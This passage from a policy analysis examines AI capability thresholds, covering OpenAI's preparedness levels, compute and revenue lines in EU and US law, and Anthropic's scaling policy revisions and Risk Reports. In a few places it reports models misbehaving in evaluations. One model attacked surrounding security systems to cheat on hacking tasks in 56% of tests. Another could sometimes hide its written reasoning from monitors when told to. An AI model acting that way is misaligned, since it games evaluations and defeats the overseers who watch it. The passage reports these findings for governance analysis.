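This can still be the right rule for deciding when to add safeguards. If missing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the formula used for the river town's cut points implies that the developer should act once the probability of danger reaches 5%. The rule also gives developers a reason to improve their tests, since better evidence may let them avoid expensive safeguards on a harmless model. If safeguards were required only after proof of danger, developers would have a reason to avoid testing.

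The phrase is much less useful as a description of risk. "Cannot rule out" could mean a 6% chance or a 60% chance, and neither Anthropic in May 2025 nor OpenAI in August 2026 published a figure with its announcement. A government deciding whether to prepare for attacks would want to know which it was. Google DeepMind builds the same uncertainty into one of its tracked levels, which a model reaches when the company "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control. Better tests could move a model out of that level even if the model hadn't changed.

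How long the uncertainty lasts depends on the capability. Astra's cyberattacks ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, and a working attack proves that the model can produce one. For biological weapons, nobody can ethically run the decisive test, so assessors rely on partial substitutes. Nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, it still had no clear answer. In both fields, a failed test is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or better tools. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

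### Differences within a level

OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest) as High in both cybersecurity and biology. But in its summary of the cybersecurity tests, OpenAI credits only Sol and Terra with finding flaws and parts of attacks. Those two also run with new classifiers that monitor the models' internal activity. OpenAI clearly has more detailed information than the level conveys, and uses it to choose safeguards.

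Safeguards at the same level also change over time. OpenAI released its first model with a High rating in cybersecurity in February 2026. By July, Sol's safeguards were blocking about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Someone who knew only that two models were rated High could not tell how capable or well protected either was.

A higher capability level does not necessarily mean a more dangerous product, because the level doesn't measure how the model behaves. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave Sol and Astra very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, while Sol refused 59%.

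Less reassuringly, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. Astra's greater ability makes any failure more serious, but its better behaviour makes some failures less likely. A single capability level cannot show the net effect on risk, much as a hurricane's category does not show how much water it will bring.

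Critical is OpenAI's top level, so a successor twice as good at cyberattacks as Astra will get the same rating. The first Critical rating was informative because it marked a change, but later ones will reveal little about progress. The level can still guarantee a minimum set of safeguards and mark a first in biology or self-improvement, where OpenAI has not yet rated a model Critical. Adding a higher level would make sense if OpenAI had a distinct response to attach to it, such as keeping a model off any network. Otherwise, the test results would be more useful than another label.

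### Compute and revenue in law

Lawmakers have mostly used measurable proxies, rather than precise thresholds for dangerous abilities, to decide which developers must assess their models or publish safety plans. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer then has to test the model and reduce the risks. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its most extensive requirements are for those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish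 safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

Counting training operations is useful because a developer can estimate the total before the model exists, and a regulator can check the figure against hardware records. Nobody has to decide what "significantly help" means. More computing has also generally produced more capable models.

The main objection is that the relationship between training compute and capability keeps changing. Anthropic illustrates its research threshold with a year in which algorithms become three times as efficient. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take only 10²⁵ in about two years, so a new model with that ability could fall well below California's line. Developers can also improve a model with relatively little extra training. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities "without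 as much training as the previous paradigm". As computing gets cheaper, a fixed line will also cover more models that are no longer unusually capable.

The AI Act partly allows for this. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose one. Both exceptions bring back the judgement that the threshold was meant to avoid, but only in disputed cases.

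Revenue is a worse guide to danger. A start-up with $50 million in revenue could build a model as good at cyberattacks as Astra, while a much larger company might sell only harmless models. The case for a revenue threshold is that large developers can afford the paperwork and usually have the most users. It spares small firms, but some of them may have the weakest safeguards.

A proxy such as compute works better for deciding which models to test than for deciding how dangerous they are. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic did a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which also counts gains in efficiency, or after six months of accumulated improvements. The results then determined the safeguards. The threshold for testing can be fairly low, because an unnecessary test is far less disruptive than an unnecessary halt to development.

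## How capability thresholds have shaped AI developers' decisions

Capability thresholds can change both which safeguards a company builds and what it is willing to conclude about its own models. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which in September 2023 became the first developer to adopt a policy built on such thresholds.

### A target that many teams could share

Anthropic says the ASL-3 requirement prompted its work on classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also reports that it could meet the standard at a reasonable cost.

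Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy and later led its rewriting, says researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy. But other parts of the company, he says, did much of the work. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that customers use and keep running costs low. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who should be exempt, and made sure that partner companies offering the models ran the same checks. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. A published standard, with a named officer responsible for it, gave them a common goal, as an orange warning does for a bus company and a shelter manager.

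Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without something like the policy, though he is unsure whether it was worth the effort. There is no good comparison for testing his belief. Some other developers built similar classifiers, but the largest of them had adopted similar policies too, and fear of bad publicity might have led any of them to build the classifiers.

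The effect on security was more mixed. The standard led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky worries that this drew attention away from duller measures that protect against many kinds of attack.

A standard also doesn't guarantee that the safeguards keep working. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post on the company's risk assessment. Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of weapons, though no higher than "low".

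### A cliff that grew with each level

ASL-3 was difficult but achievable. Karnofsky says people generally understood the levels above it to require protecting model weights from state-backed hackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

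Declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold could therefore have severely damaged the company. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the capabilities in question or that the safeguards would be strong enough. He does not think the company made any unreasonable judgments.

The size of the cliff effect at a threshold depends on what the next level requires. Suppose a dangerous model would do 100 units of damage, which stronger safeguards would prevent. If the safeguards cost 5 units, they are worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 5%. If the only adequate safeguard is a pause that costs 60 units, it is worthwhile only above 60%. A policy that requires the company to act unless it is 95% sure that a model is safe sets the threshold at 5% in both cases. Following that policy is the company's best choice when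 the safeguards cost 5 units, but if it must pause, it would rather not follow the policy when the chance is between 5% and 60%.

Competition widens the conflict between a company's interests and the public's. If other developers would release equally dangerous models anyway, a pause might prevent only half of the damage. If that half amounts to 50 units and pausing costs 60, pausing is not worthwhile even for a company that is certain its model is dangerous. The public might weigh this differently, since it would suffer much of the damage while the company would bear most of the cost of pausing.

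Karnofsky's testimony is good evidence that the incentive existed, because he was well placed to see it and admitting that risk assessments were under pressure reflects badly on his employer. But he had been pushing for a new policy since February 2025, and this pressure was one of his main arguments for it. His assurance that the company made no unreasonable calls is weaker evidence, because people seldom notice their own judgement shifting and employees have obvious reasons not to accuse colleagues. To find out whether the incentive changed any decision, an outsider would have to compare the internal evidence with the published conclusion, as researchers did with the hunger surveys.

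### Changing the definition near the line

In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 security had to withstand, in what it called a minor revision. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees under a government's control. A revised footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

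Karnofsky's account suggests one reason for it. Staff disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required security that could stop even a technically skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard had never covered such people. If they were right, the footnote only settled an ambiguity.

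The objection is that a skilled employee with access is an obvious threat to anything valuable. If the stricter reading was correct, Anthropic lowered its own standard when it was about to miss it. The timing does not show which reading is right, because people often study a rule closely only when it is about to apply to them. Anthropic did at least publish a marked-up copy of the policy showing outsiders exactly what had changed, whereas analysts who slightly skew a hunger estimate leave no such record.

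In the policy's first year, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after the three-month limit. It disclosed the delay, then extended the limit to six months so that testers would not have to rush. Better testing is a good reason to allow more time, but a three-day overrun is weak evidence that testers needed another three months.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the policy's thresholds, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It added that ruling out this ability was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

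Crossing the lower threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own. The company had already promised to publish sabotage risk reports for all models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, without first deciding whether they had crossed the threshold. The public may therefore have lost little documentation, but it did lose a marker of when AI could replace a junior researcher.

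### Version 3 and the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by describing a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped both the promise and the escalating levels of safeguards. Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, and on 2 December its policy page listed version 3.4, from July, as the latest.

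Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the threshold for automated research, for example, Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work, have AI search the logs for threats, and pursue ambitious security projects. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, which it does not promise to meet alone. Each developer would have to make a strong argument that its models will not significantly help anyone cause a catastrophe, including teams backed by powerful states and the developer's own chief executive.

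Critics saw Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause as a breach of that promise. Such a promise matters most when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it as pausing was becoming expensive. Any commitment that officials can rewrite has this weakness. Austin's officials also rewrote the city's COVID-19 triggers, although they made them stricter.

Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that he regrets giving the impression of a binding promise. The policy also had an escape clause in a footnote. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The clause makes it harder to say that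 Anthropic broke its word, although most people read a footnote less carefully than an opening sentence.

Karnofsky also defends the change on its merits. He argues that a company that paused alone would let less careful developers take the lead, and would probably look alarmist because it couldn't yet prove the danger. He thinks pausing might still be right in some future circumstances, but that nobody can specify them well enough in advance to make a good rule. He preferred to revise the promise early and explain why, rather than abandon it at the last moment.

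In their analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view and became more positive. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, although they had already doubted that it would pause. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. But they note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and they argue that keeping the promise while relying on the escape clause would have given it a reason to understate how much risk its models added. On balance, they prefer honesty about constraints to a commitment that the company would not follow.

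Their argument is persuasive if the alternative was an empty promise. Karnofsky thinks it was, because he does not believe any leading developer will slow down significantly on its own under such a policy. OpenAI's handling of Astra is a partial counterexample, since the company paused some work within a day because of a possible Critical rating. But that delay lasted only weeks, and OpenAI could build the safeguards it needed. Karnofsky similarly concludes from ASL-3 that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

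### What a Risk Report keeps and loses

Version 3 requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report explains how the company's models could cause a catastrophe, what reduces that risk, how much risk remains, and why the company thinks the benefits justify it. The report doesn't have to show that the risk is below a set level. Karnofsky expects this to make it easier for the company to be honest, because concluding that the risk is high no longer forces a pause.

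A long explanation can preserve much of the information that an alert level discards. The second report, in August 2026, ran to 186 pages. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the danger from misaligned models into separate claims about matters such as whether the models have hidden abilities and whether monitoring would catch harmful behaviour. Readers can accept one claim and dispute another, which a single label such as "ASL-3" doesn't allow.

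Each danger still gets a short verbal rating. The rating for misaligned models rose from "very low" to "low", while the rating for automated research stayed at "low", though with less confidence than before. Someone who reads only these ratings learns about as much as they would from a colour-coded alert level.

The report also shows how a threshold can affect the wording of an estimate even when crossing it doesn't trigger a pause. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of 2, the value at which the threshold for automated research begins. The private version, described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), was less definite and gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

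METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had worked with Karnofsky on the original idea for these policies, read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. If that estimate had a standard error of 0.2 and was as likely to be too high as too low, there would be a 44% chance that the true factor exceeded 2, though Anthropic's doubts about the estimate would lower that figure. "Less than 2" would also describe a factor of 1.2, so public readers could not tell that the question was close. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

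METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models covered was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. The review compares private evidence with a public conclusion, which Karnofsky's testimony could not do. It shows that the published wording understated how close the company was to the threshold, though not that Anthropic gave the wrong answer.

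Outside review is limited by what the company allows. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another section and disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. Anthropic did neither. In November, METR published a deeper study, which found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). This time, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

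Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also request a review, but thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the Trust had not done so for the August report.

The bigger loss is that no rating in a Risk Report obliges the company to stop. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether to go ahead. The board and the Trust must both approve the report if the company admits that AI such as its own poses a high risk and relies heavily on the claim that its models add little to the danger from everyone else's. If they approve it, the work can continue.

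### A threshold declared in a prospectus

Anthropic's view of the threshold for automated research changed quickly in November 2026, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The company's statements in the table come from Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Conclusion about the threshold |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's Risk Report puts the speed-up at less than a factor of 2 |
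| 2 November | Anthropic's prospectus warns that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR finds it plausible that models had crossed it by 15 July |
| 9 November | Anthropic says its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met it, but is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic's amended prospectus says the company has met it |

The last two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling in the pace of progress that the company either expects or observes. Anthropic based its decision on its forecasts for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. Its evidence about speed tends to arrive late because a benchmark can improve only after the research behind the improvement is finished. Acting on a forecast avoids some of that delay. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had already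 concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

The nearest equivalent threshold in the old policy implied a pause, whereas the new policy requires Anthropic to carry out its own plans for logging, security and testing, and to report on them with outside review. Anthropic declared the new threshold met based on a forecast, as one would expect if companies are more willing to admit meeting a threshold when the consequences are less drastic. But this is a single case, and there are other explanations. A company selling shares has to warn investors about serious risks, and METR had just published its findings.

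The declaration was also easy to miss. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic also did not specify in the prospectus which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected. A sentence in a share prospectus is much less useful to people trying to prepare than a public alert, and it contains much less information than a published forecast with a range.

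### Staying below a legal compute line

Legal thresholds based on training compute also give developers an incentive to stay just below them. A developer planning to train a model with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations could cut the total by 18%, to 9 × 10²⁴, and fall below the 10²⁵ threshold above which the European Union presumes systemic risk. The model would probably be only slightly less capable.

There seems to be no public evidence that any developer has deliberately kept a model below a regulatory threshold, only predictions that some will. The incentive to do so is also limited. The European Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk anyway, and in California a developer that already has one model above the threshold gains little by keeping the next one below it. The incentive is strongest for a company approaching a threshold for the first time.

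Such avoidance would be hard to detect with bunching analysis. The hunger researchers had more than 9,000 reports, while few AI models fall near either legal line, and developers often keep their training totals secret. If outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations could appear anywhere from 4.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁵, which would make any surplus just below the line harder to see. Even a clear surplus might not be due to avoidance, because more efficient training also reduces the total. An internal plan that originally called for a larger run would be much better evidence, and a regulator with access to company records could ask for such plans.
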